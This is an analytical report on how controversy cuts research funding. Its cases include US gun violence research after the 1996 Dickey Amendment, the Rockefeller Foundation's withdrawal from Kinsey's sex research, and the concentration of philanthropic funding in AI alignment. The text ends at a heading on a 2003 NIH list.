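# How Funders' Fear of Controversy Shapes Which Research Survives, in Other Fields and in AI Alignment

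## How controversy cuts off research money

Universities, institutes and independent researchers depend on money from governments, foundations, companies and rich individuals. That money usually stops for ordinary reasons, such as a project ending, disappointing results or a shrinking budget. Sometimes it stops because of controversy. A donor turns out to be a criminal, a legislature objects to a subject, or a circle of researchers gets a bad name, and someone decides that the connection does more harm than good. In the United States, this has happened in some form to research on gun injuries, sexual behavior, ways of cooling the planet, online misinformation and the safety of artificial intelligence. Some of the work ended, and some continued under another name or with another funder.

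Such an episode can end a *research program*, a sustained line of work with its own question, methods, people and money. A program is usually smaller than a department, so it can end while the department carries on as before. It is also larger than a grant, so it can survive losing one.

### What the controversy is about

Sometimes the controversy is about the donor. A *tainted donor* is one whose conduct makes recipients unwilling to be linked to the money. Jeffrey Epstein, a financier convicted in 2008 of soliciting a minor for prostitution, had funded mathematical biology at Harvard, and the later outcry was about him rather than the research.

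A *stigmatized topic* is one that brings political, legal or reputational harm to whoever funds research on it. Recently, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, and the National Science Foundation both used lists of words to pick which grants to target. The agencies disclosed the words in court documents, as Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding*. A word list selects grants by subject, regardless of how respectable the grant holders are.

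A research program can also suffer through *guilt by association*, when funders object to its people, venue or community rather than its subject. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, publicly withdrew a grant recommendation to the AI researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable. The withdrawal was reported in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety work. That decision was based on Wentworth's own statements. In harsher cases, a whole group suffers because of one member's conduct or a conference's guest list.

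These kinds of controversy call for different responses. A program with a disgraced donor can look for one with a better reputation, but a program on a stigmatized topic has the same problem with every new funder. Its researchers are therefore more likely to try *relabeling*, which means continuing much the same work under a name or framing that attracts less hostility. Where the problem is association, a new name does little for researchers whom everyone still recognizes, and a new host or new leadership may help more. Real cases often combine these problems, and a program can have both a disgraced donor and an unpopular subject.

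### Who cuts the tie

In a *funder exit*, a funder decides to stop paying for a topic, a method or a group. Saying that a program "lost its funding" leaves out who made that decision. Gun research is the standard American example. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to promote gun control. The law did not forbid research, but the agency was frightened and then avoided most of the subject. Its retreat also had a *chilling effect*, which occurs when researchers or funders avoid lawful work because they expect trouble, even if nobody has withdrawn any money.

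In other cases, the recipient refuses the funder's money. Harvard's president Drew Faust decided in 2008 to accept nothing more from Jeffrey Epstein, and in 2013 a dean turned down several professors who asked the university to reconsider, according to *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein’s Connections to Harvard*, a review published by a later president, Lawrence Bacow. Epstein was still interested in giving, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted nine gifts from him after his conviction, as MIT News reported.

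The Sackler family, whose company Purdue Pharma sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin, met similar refusals. London's National Portrait Gallery gave up a £1 million grant on 19 March 2019, and the Tate galleries followed two days later, according to Frieze's *Sackler Trust Suspends Donations as Galleries Cut Ties Over Opioid Links*. The family's British trust paused new giving only after these refusals, and it promised to honor existing commitments, as Fortune (2019) reported.

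In both the Epstein and Sackler cases, it was mostly recipients who cut ties, so the cases are weak evidence about how frightened funders behave. They are better evidence about frightened recipients, who have to weigh their reputation against money they could have kept. Some decide late and return a gift or pass it on to charity. Inside Philanthropy's *Epstein, Science, and the Power of Saying No to Money* called this respectable but inferior to declining the gift at the start.

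Research can also lose its funding because the funder collapses, without anyone making a decision about the research. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built on a table of 323 events. The exchange failed that November. When a funder goes bankrupt, its estate can demand that recipients return money they have already received, which is called a *clawback*. This can hurt more than a cancelled grant, since a small institute may have already spent the money on salaries.

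### Who pays for research

American universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2024. The federal government supplied 55 percent of it and the universities themselves about 26 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). Nonprofit organizations, including foundations, paid 5.7 percent, business 5.4 percent, and state and local governments 5.2 percent.

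Controversy affects each kind of funder differently. Government agencies usually award grants through competitions reviewed by outside scientists, which protects researchers from the whims of any one official. But legislators set an agency's budget and can punish it for a single grant. A foundation has no voters to fear, but it has a board and a founder to satisfy and a reputation to protect. Companies pay for work that serves their business and can stop when it no longer does. A host university pays for buildings and many professors' salaries, and it lends its name and its lawyers, so it can close a center that still has grants or keep one going for a while after the grants end.

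Individual wealthy donors are the hardest research funders to see. Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* cites estimates that philanthropy supplies at least 20 percent of research funding at US institutions. The figure in the federal statistics is 5.7 percent, probably lower in part because income from old gifts can be recorded as the university's own money. There is no universal system for reporting such gifts. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, told the broadcaster that big universities often save their scrutiny for the biggest donors, and many of Epstein's gifts were fairly small.

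Nonprofits' share of research funding also varies widely by subject. In 2024, they paid for 20 percent of university research in political science and 19 percent in economics, but less than 3 percent in computer science. For any one program, *funding concentration* (how much it depends on one funder or a few) is a more useful measure than the national average.

### Why some researchers are easy to lose

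When a grant ends, a tenured professor keeps most of their salary. But the grant often pays the doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians who do much of the daily work, and they have to find other funding or another job within weeks or months.

The best measurement of this comes from a study of grants that involved no scandal. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the R01, the NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory, which runs for four or five years before its holder must apply to renew it. They looked only at grants that the NIH renewed, and more than a fifth of these still had a gap of over 30 days between the old money and the new. They used tax records to compare people in laboratories with a gap to people in similar laboratories without one, before and after the old grant ran out.

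In laboratories that held a single R01, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to drop out of US employment, an increase of about 40 percent, and the effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points among students and postdocs, with no detectable effect among faculty. Of the people who dropped out, about half appear to have left the country permanently, and most published less afterwards. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so the damage comes early. One laboratory head described a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came through.

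The funding gap showed no effect on employment or earnings in laboratories with more than one R01. A second grant was enough to support people through it. This is the clearest available evidence that funding concentration affects whether people stay.

Tham and colleagues studied delays in funding, whereas a funder that leaves over a controversy doesn't renew its grants at all. Such an exit seems likely to do at least as much damage, although one announced a year ahead might do less than an unexpected two-month gap. The NIH's grant spending ran about 20 percent behind the previous year's from May through July 2025, though the agency still spent its whole budget by the end of September. Institutions nevertheless cut staff and admitted fewer graduate students, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The AAMC represents medical schools, which have an interest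 in steady grants, but the pattern is what one would expect from the tax records.

All this makes it harder to say when a research program has ended. The clearest case is when the institute closes and its website goes offline. A program can also keep its name and director but lose the staff who knew how to run the experiments. It can keep its staff but attract no new researchers, and then end when the existing staff retire. Or its researchers can stay employed and productive but switch to a question that is easier to fund. Nobody announces this last kind of ending, so it won't appear on a list of closed institutes.

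When enough programs lose their funding this way, the field as a whole changes. This report uses *selection effect* to mean a change in what a field studies caused by who keeps their funding rather than by anyone changing their mind.

### AI alignment and its payers

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and why they might not. An *alignment agenda* is a research program on either question. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems whose output they can no longer check themselves. Researchers in AI control look for safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its operators, and those in agent foundations try to understand idealized decision-makers mathematically before anyone builds one. *Digital minds research*, a neighboring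 field, is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

AI companies do much of this work themselves, and several governments now run institutes for it. Most of the independent work depends on philanthropy, and most of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The comparison of the largest funders below uses Manifund's November 2026 estimates, which count AI giving slightly differently and are often best guesses.

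| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
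| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |

With the smaller funders added, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the listed giving in 2025 and about 54 percent of what Manifund expects for 2026. Funding is becoming less concentrated by this measure, but counting organizations separately understates the concentration because some of them share a donor. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Across all causes, including global health, other donors supplied about 15 percent of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million of more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is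 among the first funders of Lightcone Commons.

Governments have become large funders of AI safety research, but they have not replaced the one big donor, Coefficient Giving. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a rival account, in which government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It bases this on individually listed grants, which total about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing more than that in 2025, so the list must be missing a great deal of private money, and the claim is hard to accept as it stands.

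### Four questions for every case

Understanding any such episode requires knowing who withdrew (the funder, the recipient, or a third party such as a legislature that pressured one of them), what stopped first, and what survived, under whose money and what name. The early losses, such as a student intake, a survey, or a single grant, show where the program was weakest, and they often happen well before any closure. Survival is easy to miss when the name changes. In the *Genealogy* table, the last event for reward modeling, the attempt to have machines learn from people's judgments what they want, dates from 2017. Yet papers in that line continued through 2025 under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is now a standard way to train chatbots.

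Accounts of a scandal most often skip the last question, which is what else could explain the outcome. A program that ended after a controversy might have ended anyway, because its founder retired, its method went out of date or every budget in the field shrank that year. Agent foundations lost favor with donors after 2020, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* explains this without any scandal. Large neural networks had arrived, and donors found abstract theory less convincing than experiments on real models. If a scandal had hit the same researchers in the same year, people would very likely have blamed it for the lost support.

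## Gun violence research in the United States after 1996

In 1992 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) turned its violence prevention division into a larger unit, the National Center for Injury Prevention and Control, which paid for studies of gun injuries as a health problem. The most famous, published in 1993 by Arthur Kellermann and colleagues, compared the victims of 444 homicides committed in homes with 388 neighbors of the same sex, race and age range. It found that a gun in the home was associated with a higher risk of homicide.

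The study drew wide press coverage and many critics. One critic, the economist John Lott, put the main objections to a congressional committee much later. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, Lott (2019) argued that people in danger are more likely to arm themselves, so the danger may explain why they have a gun. The same method could show that hospitals kill people, since anyone recently admitted to one is more likely to die than a healthy neighbor. Lott added that the household's own gun was the murder weapon in only 8 of the 444 cases. Researchers raise this kind of objection to many studies that compare victims with neighbors, and the usual response is to do a better study.

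The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun lobby, accused the CDC of bias and pressed Congress to abolish the injury center. Its lobbyist Chris Cox later told the New York Times that researchers "were promoting the idea that gun ownership was a disease", as HuffPost reported. The Federalist's *No, Government Isn’t ‘Banned’ From Studying Gun Violence* quotes a 1994 interview in which Mark Rosenberg, a senior official at the center, spoke of changing how Americans saw guns, "like what we did with cigarettes", which had gone from glamorous to "dirty, deadly — and banned." This gives the critics fair evidence that an official in charge of the research had a political aim, but it doesn't show that the studies were wrong.

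### What the Dickey Amendment said

The injury center survived, but in 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas, added a clause to the annual spending bill. Under the clause, "none of the funds made available for injury prevention and control" at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control." Congress also took $2.6 million away from the agency's gun work. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016), the CDC had been spending exactly that amount on firearm injury research.

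The clause bans advocacy and does not mention research. People on both sides of the gun debate accept this. Betz and colleagues, emergency physicians who want more federal money for gun violence research, stress that no ban on research exists. The Federalist, which disagrees with them on almost everything else, makes the same point. Dickey came to regret the outcome. In December 2015 he wrote to Congress that research could have continued without infringing on gun owners' rights, just as road safety research had continued without eliminating the car.

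### Why the CDC stopped anyway

The clause did not define "promote". A finding that guns at home are dangerous is an argument for gun control even if the study doesn't mention policy, and nobody could tell in advance which studies Congress would count as promoting it. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues described both CDC officials and researchers as uncertain about what they could study.

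The legislators who would judge a mistake also set the agency's budget each year, and they had just cut from it the exact amount spent on gun research. The NRA had also tried to close the whole injury center, which worked on car crashes, falls and drowning as well. An official who kept funding gun studies would therefore have had to take money from one of those other programs, and would have put all of them at risk for the sake of a small one. The threat continued because Congress renewed the clause in later spending bills.

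Caution then became routine. Rosenberg said that the cuts had "terrorized people". According to McMahon's *The need to understand Gun Violence as a Public Health Issue*, the CDC asked researchers for a "heads up" before they published anything about firearms. Betz and colleagues found that the agency's online index of more than 2,300 health topics had entries for fireworks and nail guns but none for guns.

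The Federalist doubts this story because $2.6 million was a tiny amount to an agency whose funding tripled between 1996 and 2010. But the small sum made retreat attractive, since the CDC could give up gun research, lose little money, and protect everything else.

The NIH and the CDC later responded differently to the same restriction, which helps to separate the effect of the law's wording from the effect of the fear around it. In 2011 Congress extended the restriction to the other federal health agencies, including the NIH. In 2013, after the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting, President Obama issued a memorandum stating that the amendment did not prohibit research, and the NIH began to invite proposals on firearms. Using a federal grants database, Lott found that funding for firearms research rose from $1.9 million a year in 2011–2014 to $10.8 million a year in 2015–2018, with the NIH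 supplying 89 percent of the later money. The CDC did little, although in 2015 it published a study of young men and gun crime in Wilmington, Delaware.

The difference suggests that the wording was never the main obstacle. The NIH had not lost a budget line over guns or come close to losing a center. It also lets scientists propose their own topics, whereas the CDC depends more on money that Congress sets aside by subject, so fear is not the only explanation. Obama asked for $10 million for CDC gun research. Even Lott calls this a proposal, although The Federalist writes that the administration "provided" the money. *Republicans Say No to CDC Gun Violence Research* (Beckett, 2014) reported that the Republican representative Jack Kingston would oppose the request. In March 2018, Congress declared that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence but attached no new money,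 The Nation's Health reported. The CDC did not return to the subject in earnest until Congress funded the research.

### Did the number of papers fall?

Advocates of gun research often say that publications fell by 64 percent after the amendment. The figure comes from Ted Alcorn's 2016 letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which covered the years 1960 to 2014. Alcorn worked for Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun control group that also supported the study. The group announced the figure in a press release, *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016). HuffPost first reported it as a fall in spending, then corrected it to a fall in publications.

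In the interview *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period*, Alcorn (2016) explained that the share of all scientific research devoted to gun violence fell by 64 percent between 1998 and 2012. The number of papers rose until 1999 and then stayed level. Alcorn also acknowledged that nobody had yet determined who paid for these papers or how much of the change was due to funding.

Lott's testimony contains the best numerical case for the other side's view, that research "never actually declined". It reports that the number of firearms articles in medical journals stayed roughly flat from 1996 to 2012, while medical articles of all kinds increased by 133 percent. By those figures, the share of medical articles that were about firearms fell by about 57 percent, which is close to Alcorn's result. Lott and Alcorn agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether the number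 of articles or their share matters.

A third count comes from Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), who have no obvious stake in the argument. For *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, they searched a large database with 770 keyword combinations, screened the results by hand, and divided the number of gun papers in each year by the number of all papers in the same disciplines. They then used joinpoint regression, which fits a series of straight lines to the logarithm of this ratio and finds the years when the slope changes.

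| Count | What it measures | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn | Share of all scientific research | 1998–2012 | Down 64% |
| Lott | Firearms articles in medical journals | 1996–2012 | Roughly flat |
| Lott | Pages in those articles | 1996–2002 | Up from 459 to 753 |
| Lott | Pages in those articles | 2002–2012 | Down from 753 to 456 |
| Chien and colleagues | Share of papers in three disciplines | 1984–1996 | Up 18% a year |
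| Chien and colleagues | Share of papers in three disciplines | 1996–2002 | No clear change |
| Chien and colleagues | Share of papers in three disciplines | 2002–2011 | Down 8% a year |
| Chien and colleagues | Share of papers in three disciplines | 2011–2018 | Up 20% a year |

Lott's page counts fell by 39 percent during one ten-year stretch between 1996 and 2012, almost the same period in which Chien and colleagues found a decline. Lott treats the counts as virtually unchanged because those for 1996 and 2012 were almost equal. Research therefore did decline by Lott's own figures, though no one's figures show that it collapsed. The field had been growing very fast, then stopped growing, and later shrank for about a decade relative to the rest of science.

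It is harder to say how much of this the amendment caused. Growth stopped in 1996, too early for missing grants to explain, since a study usually takes a few years to reach print. The significant decline began only in 2002. Chien and colleagues suggest that the lost money had a delayed and cumulative effect, which is plausible. But gun crime also fell steeply in those years, and interest in the subject may have fallen with it. The recovery is also hard to explain by the amendment alone, because it began around 2011, just as Congress was extending the restriction to the NIH.

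Ladapo and colleagues used a better design for this question in 2013, comparing the number of papers on firearms and young people with the numbers on other leading causes of death, before and after the amendment. This controls for anything that affected medical publishing as a whole, but not for a change in gun crime. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that there was little gun research relative to the harm involved. Social Work Today's *Gun Violence Research Dramatically Underfunded, Understudied* reports a similar comparison, which found that gun violence was the least studied of the 30 leading causes of death relative to the number of people it killed, and the second least funded. Lott replies that deaths are a poor guide to what research should cost, since a drug trial is expensive and an analysis of police records is cheap. His objection to the ranking is reasonable, but it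 doesn't apply to the trend over time.

The critics also argue that federal money hardly mattered in the first place. Lott found that only 3.2 percent of firearms papers from 1992 to 2013 reported federal funding. But only 15 percent reported any funding source, so many authors may have left it out. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, read the full papers and found more. They counted 38 papers with federal health money from 1985 to 1996 and 145 from 1997 to 2013, or about three a year before the amendment and more than eight a year after it. Better disclosure probably accounts for some of the increase, but federal health funding as a whole clearly did not stop. The CDC's own spending on gun research, however, fell by 96 percent between 1996 and 2012, according to an Everytown count cited in Mother Jones'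 *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA*.

### The kind of research that survived

The number of papers in a field can stay level while their subject changes. In *Conspicuously Concealed* (2022), the sociologists Jennifer Carlson and Rina James examined whether federal gun research had really frozen after the mid-1990s or had only been through a "chill", and what sort of work had continued. They read the abstracts of gun-related projects funded from 1996 to 2016 by the NIH, the National Science Foundation, and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm.

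They found that funding had continued, especially for projects that treated guns as a matter of crime. These projects traced the harm to deliberate criminal acts and looked for solutions in policing, prosecution and prison. Public health studies often used the crime framing too, adding criminal behavior, criminal justice policy or forensic work to their concerns. A smaller group of projects focused on inequalities of race, class and gender, and another on the politics and culture of gun ownership. In *‘Knowing Through Crime’*, a shorter account for general readers, Carlson and James (2022) suggested that presenting gun violence as crime may have made some projects more "fundable" under the Dickey Amendment.

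If so, this was relabeling, but it also changed the research, because a researcher who adds crime to a proposal to get it funded then has to study crime. Carlson and James argue that the resulting knowledge favors punitive policies, whose burden falls mostly on poor and nonwhite communities.

But their design cannot show that the amendment caused the pattern. The abstracts begin in 1996, with no earlier period for comparison, and crime may have dominated federal gun research in 1990 as well. The National Institute of Justice exists to study crime and would have funded such projects under any law. The sample also leaves out the CDC, the agency the amendment targeted, and all rejected proposals. Without those proposals, one can't tell whether health researchers changed their framing or criminologists simply kept applying. Carlson and James also blame a wider "culture of crime" along with the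 law. A stronger test would follow each agency's abstracts from the 1980s onward. It could also look for a change at the NIH after 2011, when the restriction reached that agency too.

Their findings do support the more modest conclusion that when the main funder of one approach leaves, approaches with other funders make up more of the remaining research. How much this selection effect matters depends on how much the funders' choices of subject differ. Lin and colleagues found that suicide, which accounts for most American gun deaths, was a subject of 57 percent of the papers funded by health agencies but only 7 percent of those funded by the National Institute of Justice. Gun research could therefore continue for twenty years on Institute funding while most of the deaths remained largely unstudied.

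The amount the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) has spent on gun violence research is uncertain. In the blog post *NIJ grants funding gun violence research*, the criminologist Wheeler counts more than $300 million in gun-related awards since about 1998. Everytown, which was arguing for more funding, put the institute's gun violence awards for 2016 at $3.3 million. The larger figure must be based on a much broader definition of "gun-related."

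Private donors paid for much of the health research. The Joyce Foundation gave $32 million, which led to at least 240 peer-reviewed papers, according to the gun control group Giffords. The Fund for a Safer Future, a donor group, had raised $16 million by late 2013, according to Lott, although some of that was for campaigning. California set up a research center at UC Davis in 2016 with $1 million a year for five years. Many other researchers worked without grants, relying on their university salaries and on data that the police or the CDC had already collected.

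That way of working limits the questions researchers can ask. Trials and new surveys cost more than analyzing old records. Among the federally funded papers that Lin and colleagues examined, health agencies funded 27 of the 28 experiments, and the National Institute of Justice funded none. The CDC continued to build a national database of violent deaths, but *Research utility of the National Violent Death Reporting System* found that only 9.3 percent of 150 studies using it dealt specifically with firearms.

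### The missing trainees

Established gun researchers could keep publishing after 1996, but they had little money for trainees. A trainee normally learns the methods on a senior researcher's grant, publishes a few papers and then applies for their own grant. Without the senior researcher's grant, the trainee joins another laboratory and specializes in something else. Even if the money comes back ten years later, few experienced people are left to run projects, review proposals or supervise students. Alice Chen, who led Doctors for America, told HuffPost that a young scientist who saw no funding in a field was "not going to go into this field."

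By most accounts the field was tiny. One researcher who entered it around 2010 recalled that fewer than ten people in public health worked on guns full time, according to The Politic's *The Right to Research*. Alcorn put the number actively publishing in any given year at about a dozen, though the figure in Everytown's press release about the same study was "a few dozen".

In *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, gun injury researcher Wiebe (2024) tried to map who had trained whom. Wiebe classed authors as first-generation if no senior author on their first firearms paper had led one before. Anyone who later published a first firearms paper under one of them counted as second-generation, and so on. The number of first-generation authors grew from 14 in 1990 to 31 in 2000, 48 in 2010 and 79 in 2020.

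People kept entering the field, with seventeen newcomers in the 1990s and another seventeen in the 2000s, which partly contradicts the usual story. But these newcomers came from outside, and most left no successors. Thirty-five percent of second-generation authors produced a third generation, and most of the 24 third-generation authors appeared in the five years before the study. Wiebe may have missed people by starting from prominent names and following their co-authors, and a senior author isn't always a mentor. No similar map exists for another field, so it's hard to know whether 35 percent is low. The tax-record study by Tham and colleagues supports the mechanism, but the size of its effect in gun research remains a guess.

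### The return of federal money

In late 2019 Congress set aside $25 million for research on gun violence in the 2020 fiscal year, half for the CDC and half for the NIH, though the Dickey Amendment stayed in force. From 2020 to 2022 the CDC awarded about $49 million and the NIH about $100.5 million, according to a *JAMA Surgery* study described in *Lifting of federal funding ban tied to increase in gun violence research* (Poitras, 2024). Compared with 2017–2019, registered clinical trials rose by 90 percent and publications by 86 percent.

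The study's leader, Megan Ranney, had long campaigned for this money and was one of the physicians who wrote with Betz in 2016. She called federal funding a "motivator and legitimator", and noted that 47 percent of the papers since 1985 reported no funding. On this view, the grants encourage even researchers who never receive one, by showing that the subject is safe to work on.

The publication figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because gun research was already growing by about 20 percent a year relative to the rest of science. Three more years at that rate would have produced an increase of about 75 percent without any new money. Work on many of the papers from 2020 and 2021 must also have begun before the first grants arrived. Gun deaths were rising too, which Ranney accepts as part of the explanation. The increase in trials is stronger evidence, because few people can run a trial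 without a grant.

### The injury center in 2025 and 2026

The CDC's injury center remained at risk after the new funding. House Republicans proposed eliminating it in 2024, according to The Fulcrum. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services laid off much of the center's staff as part of wider cuts. NPR (2025) reported that the center lost more than 200 positions and entire teams working on car crashes, child maltreatment, drowning, brain injury and falls. The center had once protected programs like these by giving up gun research. Nothing in the reporting suggests that guns were the reason for the layoffs.

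The administration also froze the 2025 money for five of the center's programs, including firearm injury research. The White House budget office released it on August 20, about six weeks before the end of the fiscal year, according to *Senate and House Committees Reject Plan to Eliminate CDC Injury Center*. In his 2026 budget, the president proposed dissolving the center and moving its work to a new agency, but the appropriations committees in both chambers rejected the plan. The Senate committee recommended $761 million for the center, the same as in 2025, and the House committee recommended $665 million.

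The final law, which Congress passed in early 2026, gave the NIH a 0.9 percent increase, although the president had asked for a 40 percent cut, according to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bills* by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. Senator Patty Murray said the law also rejected a proposal to "chop the CDC in half", CT Mirror reported. Gun researchers can take only limited comfort from these totals, because in 1996 Congress removed their $2.6 million without closing the center or the CDC. Lin and colleagues, writing as the 2026 budget was being settled, called the renewed support "precarious".

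A center that cannot hire can also make only limited use of its budget. In September 2026, members of Congress from both parties wrote to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., about staffing and hiring barriers at the center, according to *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call* (2026) by the Safe States Alliance, which represents injury prevention workers. Universities now do more of the training. The University of Michigan's Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention offers postdoctoral fellowships and a 12-week summer course for new researchers, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship Training Program*.

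## Sex research: Kinsey in 1954 and the NIH list of 2003

The CDC gave up gun research, a small part of its budget, and kept almost everything else. The Rockefeller Foundation made a similar choice in 1954, when it stopped funding Alfred Kinsey's studies of sexual behavior, also a small program. In 2003, members of Congress attacked another group of sex researchers. The NIH defended all of them and none lost a grant, but many changed their work anyway.

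### The Rockefeller Foundation's support for Kinsey

Kinsey was a zoologist at Indiana University and the world's leading expert on gall wasps. In 1938 he took charge of a new course on marriage, found little reliable information about human sexual behavior, and began interviewing people about their sex lives. Parents and ministers objected. In 1940, according to the Kinsey Institute's *75th Anniversary Historical Review*, the university's president, Herman Wells, told him to choose between the course and the interviews, and Kinsey chose the interviews.

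The Rockefeller Foundation paid for Kinsey's research through the National Research Council, whose sex research committee picked the researchers. The committee had mostly supported studies of animals until it gave Kinsey $1,600 in 1941. By 1947 he was receiving $40,000 a year, half of what the foundation gave the committee, according to a history by the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's papers. The money paid for a team of interviewers, whom Kinsey trained himself.

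Kinsey wrote in 1944 that the police had arrested and investigated his team. He also worried that the foundation wanted to keep its distance in public. Alan Gregg, who directed its medical program, assured him that nobody there had considered any "repudiation of your work". In a letter held by the National Library of Medicine, Gregg explained that the foundation kept its name in the background because the committee had chosen Kinsey and deserved the credit.

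Kinsey's *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* came out in January 1948 and sold 200,000 copies in two months. Religious critics attacked it, but the trustees had expected worse. The scientific criticism troubled the foundation more. Kinsey had relied on volunteers, who were mostly white and college-educated, and critics wanted a smaller, random sample. The foundation invited a panel of statisticians to review the book. According to PBS's *Alfred Kinsey's Life, and Sex Research and Social Policies in America*, the panel's report was largely favorable but upheld some of the criticisms, and Kinsey had pressed the panel to soften it.

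### Why the money stopped in 1954

The foundation's stated reason for ending its support was that Kinsey could now fund his own research. In December 1948 Gregg noted that no previous grantee had produced a bestseller whose royalties far exceeded the grant behind it, and he suggested reducing the support gradually. Kinsey replied with thirteen arguments against this, the first being that the public would take it as "a vote of no confidence in the research". In May 1949 the board agreed to fund three more years, provided the royalties also went into the research.

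The foundation was therefore considering ending its support more than four years before Congress took an interest. In Alliance magazine, Rachel Wimpee of the archive center calls the three-year renewal a "tie-off grant", which gives the recipient time to find other money and lets the funder withdraw. Wimpee adds that the foundation may have used the book's success as an excuse.

But the support continued after 1952, and several other things had changed by the time it ended. Gregg had become a vice president, and Warren Weaver, a senior colleague who strongly opposed the grant, now oversaw it instead. Dean Rusk, who became the foundation's president in 1952, worried that Kinsey's work was dividing its officers and trustees. In the summer of 1953 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, to investigate tax-exempt foundations. Kinsey's second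 book, on women, appeared that September and caused a bigger outcry than the first.

According to PBS, newspapers reported in January 1954 that Kinsey and the foundation were among the committee's targets, and Rusk ended the grant. The foundation was accused of aiding communism by helping to weaken American morality. Reece led the inquiry, as The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals* reported at the time, although the Kinsey Institute's history attributes it to Senator Joseph McCarthy.

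The foundation had far more to protect than this one program, including its tax exemption. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1954* lists $19.1 million in appropriations for the year, so a grant the size of Kinsey's in 1947 would have been about 0.2 percent of the total. Rusk was willing to fight the committee in public, and TIME's *We Pay Our Way* reported that he sent it a sworn statement rejecting what he called "bizarre innuendoes". But by PBS's dating, he had already dropped the grant that was easiest to attack.

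The royalties explain why the foundation wanted to leave, but they don't fully explain why it left when it did. The first book had already made its money when the board renewed the grant in 1949, and an institute that could support itself on royalties would hardly have needed to cut its staff. The most likely explanation is that the congressional investigation led the foundation to end a grant that had lost its main defender and that it already partly wanted to drop. This is an inference from the order of events, since the archive center's history quotes no document in which Rusk names Congress as the reason.

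### How the institute survived

The Kinsey Institute, then called the Institute for Sex Research, cut both staff and research after the foundation stopped funding it. Kinsey looked for other funders with little success and died in August 1956, leaving a good deal of work unpublished. He had hoped to collect 100,000 sexual histories, and his team gathered about 18,000. The lost grant explains little of that shortfall, because the team had completed roughly 12,000 histories in its first fifteen years and at that pace would have needed more than a century to reach the target.

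Indiana University stood by the institute, and the interviews already on file were cheap to analyze. Kinsey's colleagues used them to finish two of his projects, a book on pregnancy and abortion in 1958 and one on sex offenders in 1965. In 1957 the US Public Health Service also gave the institute $151,693 to study sex offenders, a grant that TIME's *Capsules* (1957) called a "life-saving transfusion". The article described the Rockefeller money as only then running out. The National Academy of Sciences' *Committee for Research in Problems of Sex, 1920-1965*, a guide to the committee's papers, lists progress reports on Kinsey's work up to 1957, so a little support may have continued after 1954.

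The government's grant was for research on crime, the same framing that later helped gun researchers. Kinsey had mainly asked what ordinary people do sexually, and that was harder to fund. According to the institute's own history, it planned studies on many topics over the next two decades, but funding agencies paid only for those on homosexuality (as a "deviance"), sexual health and aging.

The institute kept "sex research" in its title until 1982 rather than hide its subject behind a new name, and it added Kinsey's name in 1981. Capshew, in *The Kinsey Institute*, calls the years after Kinsey's death "a quarter-century of normal science". As the university's official historian, he has reason to be kind, but the institute's publications support his description. Losing its funder made the program smaller and narrower but did not end it.

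### The list of 2003

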